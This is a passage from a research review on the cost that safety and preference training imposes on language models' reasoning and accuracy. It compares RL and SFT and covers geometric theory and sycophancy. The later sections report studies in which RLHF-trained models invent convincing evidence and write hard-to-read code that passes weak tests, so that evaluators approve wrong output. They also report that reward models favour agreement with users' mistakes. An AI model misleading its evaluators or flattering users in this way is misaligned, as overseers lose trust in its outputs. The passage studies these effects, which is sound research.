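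Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by learning from wrong answers. To test whether this mattered, the team ran two more methods on the chemistry task. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, and it behaved much like GRPO. The other, a relative of DPO called SimPO, used correct and incorrect answers that other models had written, and it behaved much like SFT. The old abilities were protected because the model wrote its own training answers as it learned, which researchers call on-policy training. Developers often run DPO on answers from other models too, so it may have the same weakness.

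### The nearest policy that solves the task

Suppose that a base model answers a prompt badly with probability 0.6, gives good answer A with probability 0.3 and gives good answer B with probability 0.1. One way to make it always answer well is to discard the bad answer and keep the good ones in proportion, which gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. Each good answer is now 2.5 times as likely as before, so

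KL(new ‖ base) = 0.75 · ln 2.5 + 0.25 · ln 2.5 = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

Imitating a teacher who always gives answer B also produces perfect accuracy, but it moves the model much further:

KL(new ‖ base) = 1 · ln(1 / 0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30

No policy that gives only good answers can have a divergence below 0.92. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the good answers, in their original proportions, always gives the policy closest to the starting point. They then describe reinforcement learning as repeating this operation. The model generates answers, the reward picks out the good ones, and the update moves the model towards them. Under certain conditions, this process ends at the policy closest to the starting point among all those that earn full reward.

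The proof requires the reward to be 0 or 1, and the set of policies that the model can represent to have a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. It also assumes that each update fits the selected answers almost completely, whereas a real gradient step fits them only partly. If the example has one adjustable logit per answer, the expected first step raises A's logit three times as much as B's, because the model writes A three times as often. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B. If training ended with the model always giving A, the divergence would be 1.20. That is still much lower than the divergence of the teacher's solution, but the model's answers would be less varied because it would no longer give B.

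The theory and the measurements also use different versions of KL divergence, which depends on which model comes first. The theorem uses KL(new ‖ base), while the curve that best predicted forgetting used KL(base ‖ new). In the example, the second version is infinite for both solutions, because both completely drop an answer that the base model often gave. If every unwanted answer instead keeps a probability of 1 per cent, the divergence is about 2.1 for the proportional solution and 3.2 for the teacher's, so the proportional solution still has the smaller divergence. In the digit experiment, the theorem's version accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in forgetting, almost as much as the other version.

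Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet explained why a model's divergence on a new task should predict its losses on old ones. Reducing the divergence directly may not have the same benefit, since a heavier KL penalty did not fully repair InstructGPT's losses.

### How recently the model must have written the text

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *S2T-RLHF*, reports a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models. After training each model on one task, the team measured its average loss in performance across the other tasks, MATH and two safety tests. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss elsewhere, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model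 has to reach a target from a list of numbers.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

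These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation, usually learned less but also forgot little. Like Shenfeld's team, Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from on-policy data.

However, they doubt that KL divergence explains it. Across their smaller models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. GRPO on Countdown gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a divergence of 34.9 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 0.9 points, while SFT on its own correct MMLU answers gave a divergence of only 3.0 and lowered them by 14.0 points. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so tasks with longer answers tend to have higher values, but higher divergence doesn't always mean more forgetting within a single task either.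 On MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers gave the same Qwen model three times the divergence of SFT on its own answers (9.2 against 3.0) and a slightly smaller loss (11.9 points).

Their own explanation starts from a simulation in which the model's probability forms two hills, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT spreads probability to cover every new example, taking some from the old hill. Reinforcement learning moves the second hill towards the new task and leaves the old one almost intact. This result depends on the starting point. With only one hill, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT, and with two hills it began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Consistent refusal may be that far from the existing behaviour of a model that usually complies with harmful requests.

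The most useful finding for developers is that forgetting depends on when the model writes its training examples. SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

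The theory in *RL's Razor* does not predict this failure, because a model's own correct answers represent exactly the nearest solution. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues used too few samples. They drew five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice, so the model could have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Its divergence on MMLU reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, which suggests that it ended up far from the nearest solution.

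### Rewriting safety examples

None of these experiments used safety as the new task, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* applies the idea to refusal training. Before training, the model rewrites each chain of thought in an existing safety dataset, and then each reply, in its own words. A filter rejects rewrites that exceed 5,000 tokens or in which the model comments on the rewriting task, and the original text is kept instead. The model then goes through ordinary SFT on the resulting dataset.

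In the main tests, safety training updated every weight of s1.1-7B. Before that training, the model averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers to 38.3 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
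| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the text helped with all three datasets, but reasoning scores stayed between 9 and 16 points below where they started. The average reasoning score of s1.1-32B was 68.4 per cent before DirectRefusal training, 47.0 per cent after training on the original text, and 60.1 per cent after training on the rewritten text. Only combining rewritten text with QLoRA made s1.1-7B safer without lowering its average reasoning score, which ended at 59.2 per cent.

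The differences between datasets suggest that who wrote the text is only part of the explanation. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence of reasoning, and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step structure. STAR-1 has longer, more varied reasoning, and rewriting it gained only 3.4 points. Rewriting may therefore help largely by breaking up a rigid template, which another model could perhaps do as well.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the amount of original text from DirectRefusal. Accuracy on MATH problems was 56.6 per cent after training on 100 examples and 16.4 per cent after 600. When they fixed the total at 600 and increased the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent. Both series appear to include a run with 600 original examples, yet these runs scored 16.4 and 29.0 per cent. Individual results are therefore quite noisy, but the overall trend is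 much larger than the gap between these two runs.

The researchers also found that accuracy fell as the model's maths answers became less similar to those it gave before training. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because a model that starts refusing maths problems or skipping its reasoning will give answers that are both dissimilar and wrong, whatever caused the change.

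In these tests, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, solved 19.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems, but Niu and colleagues measured 74.8 per cent for it on MATH. A gap that large probably comes from answer formats or other details of the test. Such details could also explain some of the apparent loss of reasoning after safety training, and some of the recovery.

### Refusals that the model writes itself

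Rewriting needs safe examples to start from. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have the model write them from scratch. Their method assumes that a model which complies with harmful requests often still knows that they are harmful. It has four steps:

1. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. Let a frozen copy of the model write its reasoning and reply. For harmless prompts, it answers without the instruction.
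3. Keep only the responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, accepts.
4. Train the model on these responses without the instruction, so that it learns to refuse when nobody has told it to.

The supporting theory divides the cost of a training target into two parts. If the classifier accepts a share α of the answers that the model would naturally write, then for any target made up only of accepted answers,

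KL(target ‖ model) = −ln α + excess

The first part is unavoidable, and the second, the excess, measures how far the target departs from the model's own accepted answers. In the earlier example, α is 0.4, so the unavoidable part is 0.92. The teacher who always gives answer B adds an excess of ln 4, or 1.39, for a total of 2.30. For a model that refuses a harmful prompt only once in 100 attempts, the unavoidable part alone is ln 100, or 4.6. Self-written text can reduce the excess but not the unavoidable part, which is large when the required change in behaviour is large.

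The instruction in step 1 also adds some excess, because the refusals it produces differ from those the model would write unprompted. But without it there would be too little useful data. Lee and colleagues tested a version that samples five responses without the instruction and keeps a prompt only if all five are safe. A prompt the model refuses half the time would pass this test only 3 per cent of the time, so the dataset consists mostly of prompts the model already handles well. On Qwen3 8B, this version made the model slightly worse on their combined measure of safety and over-refusal.

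The main experiments trained seven reasoning models with LoRA. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, followed by the share of harmful answers on HarmBench. SafeChain and STAR-1 are existing datasets that contain text from larger models.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0% / 68.4% | 39.9% / 58.6% | 41.7% / 56.6% | 44.0% / 40.4% |
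| Qwen3 4B | 74.5% / 38.2% | 73.9% / 43.7% | 74.6% / 33.7% | 77.2% / 9.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1% / 35.1% | 78.7% / 41.2% | 78.6% / 24.4% | 78.4% / 9.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 69.2% / 57.0% | 69.3% / 51.0% | 68.2% / 53.0% | 69.6% / 40.2% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67.7% / 52.3% | 64.1% / 44.5% | 64.5% / 21.3% | 67.6% / 27.1% |

ThinkSafe never lowered these models' reasoning scores by more than a point, and it usually made the models much safer. But several of the other results also show no loss of reasoning, perhaps because LoRA limited the damage. On Qwen3 8B, every method raised the average score, and even DirectRefusal raised the GPQA score from 50.7 to 59.4 per cent. Training on short refusals is unlikely to teach a model graduate-level science, so the original model probably lost marks for some reason other than poor reasoning.

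The most direct test of whether it matters which model wrote the training text was an exchange between two models of similar size. Qwen3 1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each wrote a safety dataset with the same method, then trained on the other's. Both got worse at reasoning. Qwen fell 22.6 points, from 64.9 to about 42 per cent, well below the DeepSeek model's own 53.8 per cent. Copying a weaker reasoner can't fully explain why Qwen scored lower than that reasoner, and it can't explain why the DeepSeek model lost accuracy after training on a stronger model's text.

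Unfamiliar text doesn't always do damage. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text; a value of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For Qwen3 1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35. Yet the model's reasoning average, 64.9 per cent before training, was 65.0 after training on STAR-1 and 64.4 after ThinkSafe. Familiar text can also do harm. When the team removed the reasoning from the self-written refusals, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average fell to 64.1 per cent. Training a model to think before some answers and not others may disrupt its tendency to do so, regardless of who wrote the examples.

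ThinkSafe generates all its data before training, an approach that failed in *Retaining by Doing*. It may have avoided the same losses because LoRA restricts the update and because the dataset includes the model's normal answers to harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two methods in which the model writes new answers throughout training.

One was GRPO with a KL penalty and a reward from a safety classifier. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes an answer and is trained, at every token, towards the probabilities a teacher gives to each possible next token. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, given the instruction to refuse whenever a prompt was harmful.

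The team ran this comparison only on Qwen3 0.6B. The safety score in the table is the average of three harmful-answer rates and the share of harmless requests the model refused, so lower is better.

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4 | 45.5% | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7% | 21.3 |
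| On-policy distillation | 28.9 | 45.7% | 37.2 |

On-policy distillation improved safety about as much as ThinkSafe did and kept slightly more reasoning, but training took about twelve times as long. Adding a KL term to ThinkSafe closed most of the reasoning gap and added only about 20 minutes of training. The term makes the model match its original probabilities on harmless prompts, which protects ordinary behaviour without limiting the change on harmful ones. All the reasoning scores are within two points of each other, and the model is too small for the ranking to be strong evidence about other models.

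### Reinforcement learning for safety

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on larger reasoning models. The reinforcement learning used the same prompts as STAR-1, but the model wrote its own responses and a reward model trained on preference data scored them. This makes the experiment closer to RLHF than most others on the safety tax. The algorithm, REINFORCE++, includes a KL penalty at each token. AIR-Bench, the safety test in the table, measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 categories of risk, on a scale from 0 to 1.

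| Model and training | AIR-Bench (higher is safer) | GPQA | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, before | 0.26 | 49.2% | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B, SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 46.5% | 86.8% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B, SFT on STAR-1 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 91.8% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B, reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 49.7% | 92.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 0.40 | 59.5% | 96.4% | 74.2% |
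| Qwen3 8B, SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.43 | 51.8% | 91.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT on STAR-1 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 95.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 58.3% | 96.4% | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning made both models safer than SFT did and kept their reasoning roughly intact. Its reasoning advantage over SFT on STAR-1 was small, and on GPQA the Qwen model did slightly better after SFT. The choice of SFT dataset mattered more. Training on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen's AIME score by 14 points and hardly improved its safety.

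SFT also improved safety more when the training text matched the model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and training on it raised the DeepSeek model's score on AttaQ, another safety test, by 0.39. The same data raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started out safer, so it had less room to improve, but it still ended with a lower score than the DeepSeek model.

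Jia and colleagues also examined whether training changed how the DeepSeek model explores solutions. They measured its uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought often changes course. On AIME problems, average uncertainty was 3.12 before training, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after SFT. They link the lower uncertainty after SFT to worse reasoning, but the SFT model's AIME score had not fallen. The lower uncertainty could instead be an early sign of less varied solutions, which average accuracy can miss.

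SAVeR², from Sun and colleagues, replaces the single safety reward with four, which measure whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether a refusal offers useful alternatives. GPT-4o does the checking, using written guidelines for each prompt. The team calls the rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o can make kinds of errors that a maths checker can't.

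The method also mixes maths, coding and other reasoning problems into the safety training and adjusts the safety gradient when the two conflict. If g is the safety gradient and h is the reasoning gradient, it uses

g′ = g − [min(0, g · h) / ‖h‖²] · h

For g = (2, 1) and h = (−1, 0), the product g · h is −2, so the formula removes the conflicting part of g and leaves (0, 1). If h were (1, 0), the gradients would not conflict and g would stay the same, whereas orthogonal projection would still reduce it to (0, 1). Removing only the conflicting part preserves more of the safety signal but protects reasoning only for small steps. The team also chooses the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, which preserves even more of the signal but could leave out the problems on which safety training is most likely to damage reasoning.

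On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8. Average general ability fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8 per cent, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. General ability rose slightly on the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the only general test the team reports is MMLU, on which the score fell from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent.

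It is hard to tell how much the rewards themselves protect reasoning, because the reasoning data and the gradient adjustment both protect it directly, whatever safety reward is used. Removing either one lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on 500 MATH problems from about 93 to 90.6 per cent, a difference of about a dozen problems.

On-policy data doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its reasoning ability, which is an important objection to *RL's Razor*. If on-policy training naturally stays close to the original model, reinforcement learning should be safe without a constraint, but in Niu and colleagues' experiments a GRPO baseline with no KL penalty lost much of its general ability. Sun and colleagues found smaller losses with a single safety reward. General ability on their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 65.5 per cent to 61.8 with GRPO and 62.1 with PPO.

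This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that training finds the nearest policy that earns full reward. That policy may still be far from the starting model. A maths task that the model already solves 40 per cent of the time requires a small change, while a safety task may require the model to reverse its usual behaviour. The form of the reward also affects how much the model changes. When every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model stops changing. With a graded safety score, acceptable refusals can still earn different rewards, so the model keeps changing long after it has become safe. If the reward doesn't measure helpfulness, it also won't penalise the model for refusing too much.

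Safety training by reinforcement learning therefore seems to need further protection for general ability, such as a KL penalty, training on reasoning problems, or projection. The successful runs by Jia's and Lee's teams both used a KL penalty. Latif and colleagues also used one, but their model still lost five points in maths, so a penalty alone is not always enough.

### Teaching behaviour during pretraining

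If the size of the correction causes the damage, developers could reduce the damage by starting with a better-behaved base model. Korbak and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Their most successful method scored passages of the training text and placed a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model still learned from all the text, but users could ask for the good kind by starting the prompt with the "good" marker. This reduced undesirable output up to tenfold and preserved performance on standard language tasks. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same feedback.

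*Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) combined similar markers with filtering, rewritten versions of unsafe web pages, and new text explaining why some requests should be refused. The team reported that the attack success rate fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent with no loss on general tasks. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, down from 45 per cent, with a small loss of general ability. Later post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

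These results make early training look promising, but they do not show that it protects advanced reasoning. The models were small by current standards, and the general tests mostly covered language, knowledge and common sense. A direct test would compare two base models, one trained with the behavioural text and one without. Both would get the same reasoning training, then safety training until they reached the same attack success rate. If this view is right, the model that learned the behaviour early should need less safety training and solve more of the hard problems afterwards.

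## The view that part of the loss comes with the goal

Restricting the update, redirecting the credit and changing the data all rest on the assumption that developers could, in principle, get the behaviour without the damage. On the opposing view, better technique can shrink the loss, but some of it comes from the goal itself and would remain even with a perfect method. There are two separate arguments for this view. One is geometric and applies even if developers have chosen exactly the right behaviour to train. The other is about what people reward, and it gets stronger as training gets better at earning the reward.

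### Overlapping directions

At any one layer, a model's activations for a prompt form a list of d numbers. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats safety and each ability as a direction in this d-dimensional space. His argument has four premises:

1. Moving the activations along the safety direction makes the model safer, and moving them along an ability's direction improves that ability.
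2. Training can move the activations only a limited distance, B, because the KL penalty makes larger moves expensive.
3. The safety direction overlaps with the directions of some abilities.
4. Some of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves and would remain in a model of any size.

If these hold, there is a limit to how much safety training can add without changing any ability. The tax rate measures how far the overlap lowers that limit:

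τ = ‖Pv‖²

Here v is the safety direction, with length 1, and P projects it onto the capability subspace, which contains every linear combination of the ability directions. The rate is 0 if v is perpendicular to all the ability directions and 1 if v lies entirely within their subspace.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), and reasoning depends only on the first axis. The safety direction's projection onto that axis is (0.6, 0), so the tax rate τ is 0.6² = 0.36. A move that doesn't affect reasoning must be along the second axis, where the safety direction has a component of 0.8. With B at 1, the most safety that training can add without affecting reasoning is therefore B√(1 − τ) = 0.8, compared with 1.0 if reasoning didn't matter.

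Squaring the overlap removes its sign. If reasoning improves towards the positive end of the first axis, a unit move along the safety direction raises it by 0.6, so there is no loss. A tax arises only if reasoning improves towards (−1, 0). Young allows for negative taxes in one of his corollaries, but he also writes that at a rate of 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability, which is true only when the two directions are opposed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a preregistered set of measurements on open models, also describes the tax as sometimes negative.

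When the directions are opposed, a developer can trade reasoning for more safety. If α is the angle between the safety direction and the direction in which reasoning improves, the greatest safety gain for a given change in capability, ΔC, is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

In the opposed version of the example, cos α is −0.6 and sin α is 0.8, which gives this frontier:

| Change in reasoning | Greatest gain in safety |
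|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.2 | 0.90 |
| −0.4 | 0.97 |
| −0.6 | 1.00 |

Giving up the first 0.2 of reasoning yields about half of the extra safety, while giving up the last 0.2 adds less than 0.03. A developer who pursues the last gains in safety therefore loses far more reasoning per unit of safety than for the earlier gains.

The frontier depends on the budget as well as the overlap. If the activations can move 1.25 along the second axis instead of 1, safety rises by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 and reasoning does not change. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the longer move produces about 56 per cent more divergence. Unless the overlap is complete, the geometry therefore forces a loss only when the budget is fixed. Niu and colleagues' null-space method may work partly for this reason, since they dropped the KL penalty and their updates moved the weights further than ordinary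 GRPO did.

RLHF also usually trains several behaviours at once, and their effects on reasoning can cancel out. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are perpendicular directions, and a unit move towards helpfulness raises reasoning by 0.6 while a unit move towards harmlessness lowers it by 0.6. A unit move midway between the two leaves reasoning unchanged and gives each behaviour about 71 per cent of its maximum gain. This is the largest equal gain possible for both, even if reasoning didn't matter.

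### The part that shrinks and the part that stays

Young divides the tax rate into two parts. If m′ abilities have nothing to do with safety and their directions are effectively random, then

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The second term arises because a model must fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap by chance. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. With 100 unrelated abilities, this part of the rate is about 2.4 per cent in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2 per cent in one with 8,192. It shrinks only if the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of unrelated abilities, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

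The first term, τ₀, sums the squared overlaps that come from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation, such as working out what a reader believes and choosing a framing to persuade them. Training a model not to manipulate could then make it a less persuasive writer, however large the model is. He makes a similar argument about the overlap between advanced chemistry and the synthesis of dangerous compounds.

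It is much less clear that mathematical reasoning belongs with these examples. Young suggests that reasoning and safety rely on some of the same computation, but he does not measure the overlap. He cites *Safety Tax* as showing that reasoning degrades more than other abilities, but Huang and colleagues reported accuracy losses only on reasoning benchmarks, so their results do not show whether other abilities degrade less.

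The theory assumes that a model encodes safety and reasoning linearly, each as a direction. If the encoding is more complicated, the angle between the two directions doesn't capture the trade-off. Even if the encoding is linear near the starting point, the directions may rotate as training moves the model away from it. The theory also uses a single average shift in the activations, whereas a real update shifts them differently for every prompt. A model could therefore in principle become safer on harmful requests with almost no change in how it processes a geometry problem, even if the two directions overlap.

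Young acknowledges these limits. He also fits his theory to earlier results on null-space projection, LoRA and weight averaging, but says they are not evidence for it, because any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them. Testing the theory would require measuring the angles before training and then checking whether they predict which abilities suffer. Testing the scaling formula would require measuring each task's rate in models of several sizes. A rate that keeps falling as models grow would suggest accidental overlap, while one that levels off would suggest a lasting trade-off. Young leaves this testing to future work, and no one seems to have published any since.

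*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the tax from a form of DPO varied sharply between tasks in one model with four billion parameters. The model's accuracy at extracting information stayed within 5 points of the original, while its accuracy fell slightly at producing JSON (a structured data format) and severely on a routing task. Young's theory allows for such differences, but the experiment did not measure the angles that would have predicted them. Another possible cause, the paper suggests, is how closely each task's format matched the preference data.

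### When raters prefer the worse answer

Young's theory takes the safety direction as given and does not ask whether it is the right one. The argument from rewards starts there, and it needs no assumption about how the model stores anything:

1. On some questions, people prefer a confident, agreeable or persuasive answer to a more accurate one.
2. A reward model fitted to their choices gives such answers higher scores.
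3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common.

On those questions, a perfect optimiser would produce the less accurate answer. Limiting the update or assigning credit more precisely could slow the change, but the less accurate answer would still earn the higher reward.

Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence for the first premise in 2023. They found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). They also analysed preference data from Anthropic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that people in that data were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs.

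In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this preference makes the trained model more sycophantic. The exact solution to the RLHF objective weights each answer by e^(r/β), so agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(r/β) than correcting ones.

For example, suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 30 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 54 per cent of the time. If the original model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same training would raise this to 2.7 per cent, so a model that already gives high probability to the correct answer is much less vulnerable.

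A reward model can favour correction even when a majority of raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses log-odds, which give strong preferences more weight. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 95 per cent prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward model favours correction overall.

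Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess or challenge, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The team also used the reward models to pick the best of several ordinary answers. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

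The second premise therefore held for a large minority of prompts. On most prompts, the same reward models scored correction higher than agreement, so more optimisation should improve those answers. The experiment used written instructions to produce clear examples of agreement and correction, and subtler flattery could be harder for a reward model to score correctly.

### Training models to convince evaluators

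A persuasive mistake may be harder for a human checker to spot than an agreeable answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to write such mistakes. They used PPO to train two seven-billion-parameter models, one to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and the other to write programs.

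The question-answering model was trained separately with each of two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about the stories, and the other had learned general preferences from the Arena platform. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. After training, 35 recruits had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program.

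Training made people approve the models' output more often in all three cases, but it barely changed how often the output was correct. The last two columns show how often people approved wrong output on problems the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output approved, before | Wrong output approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
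| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect code often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators put in no less effort, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output than on the original's.

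These results became a standard illustration of the danger, but the story experiments had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories off after about 480 tokens. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. The language model often could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so the main thing the language model could learn was to argue convincingly.

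They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using the full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and a prompt to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the new model and prompt but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two cases. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

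Wen's team said they deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence if the claim is only that training for approval can teach persuasion when the grader can't check the answer. The experiments show this, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary RLHF, and the 18- to 24-point increases in approval of wrong output are poor estimates of the effect's size there.

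### Warmth and persuasion

More recent work has looked at other behaviours that people like. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used SFT to give five models a warmer style. The models were all from 2024 and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. For training examples, the team took real conversations and rewrote the answers to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same.

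Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when users said they were sad. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so the usual benchmarks for the alignment tax would have shown almost none of this damage.

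Two comparisons suggest that the goal, rather than the training technique, caused most of the extra errors. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They also tested two models with an instruction to be warm, placed before the conversation, without any further training. The instruction had a smaller and less consistent effect than warmth training, but it still raised error rates by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. An instruction doesn't change the weights, so damage to them can't explain those errors. The team trained the open models with LoRA, which did not prevent the loss.

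The comparison isn't perfect, because the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. It also used SFT, so it doesn't show that preference training for warmth would have the same effect. But it does show that accuracy can fall when a model adopts a style people like, even if the model can still solve the same maths problems.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in political persuasion, where the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. Post-training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by as much as 51 per cent, and prompting by up to 27 per cent.

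This does not mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose researchers worked on the study, suggests that persuasive models put more claims in each answer and may run out of reliable facts. If so, a reward that also depended on the accuracy of each claim might keep much of the persuasive effect, and training for persuasion would not have to reduce accuracy.

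### Repairing the reward

Critics of the view can accept all these results and blame the reward rather than the attempt to train behaviour. Developers want helpful and truthful models, not ones that flatter users or defend wrong answers, but raters' choices are an imperfect measure of that. A better measure should therefore remove the loss.

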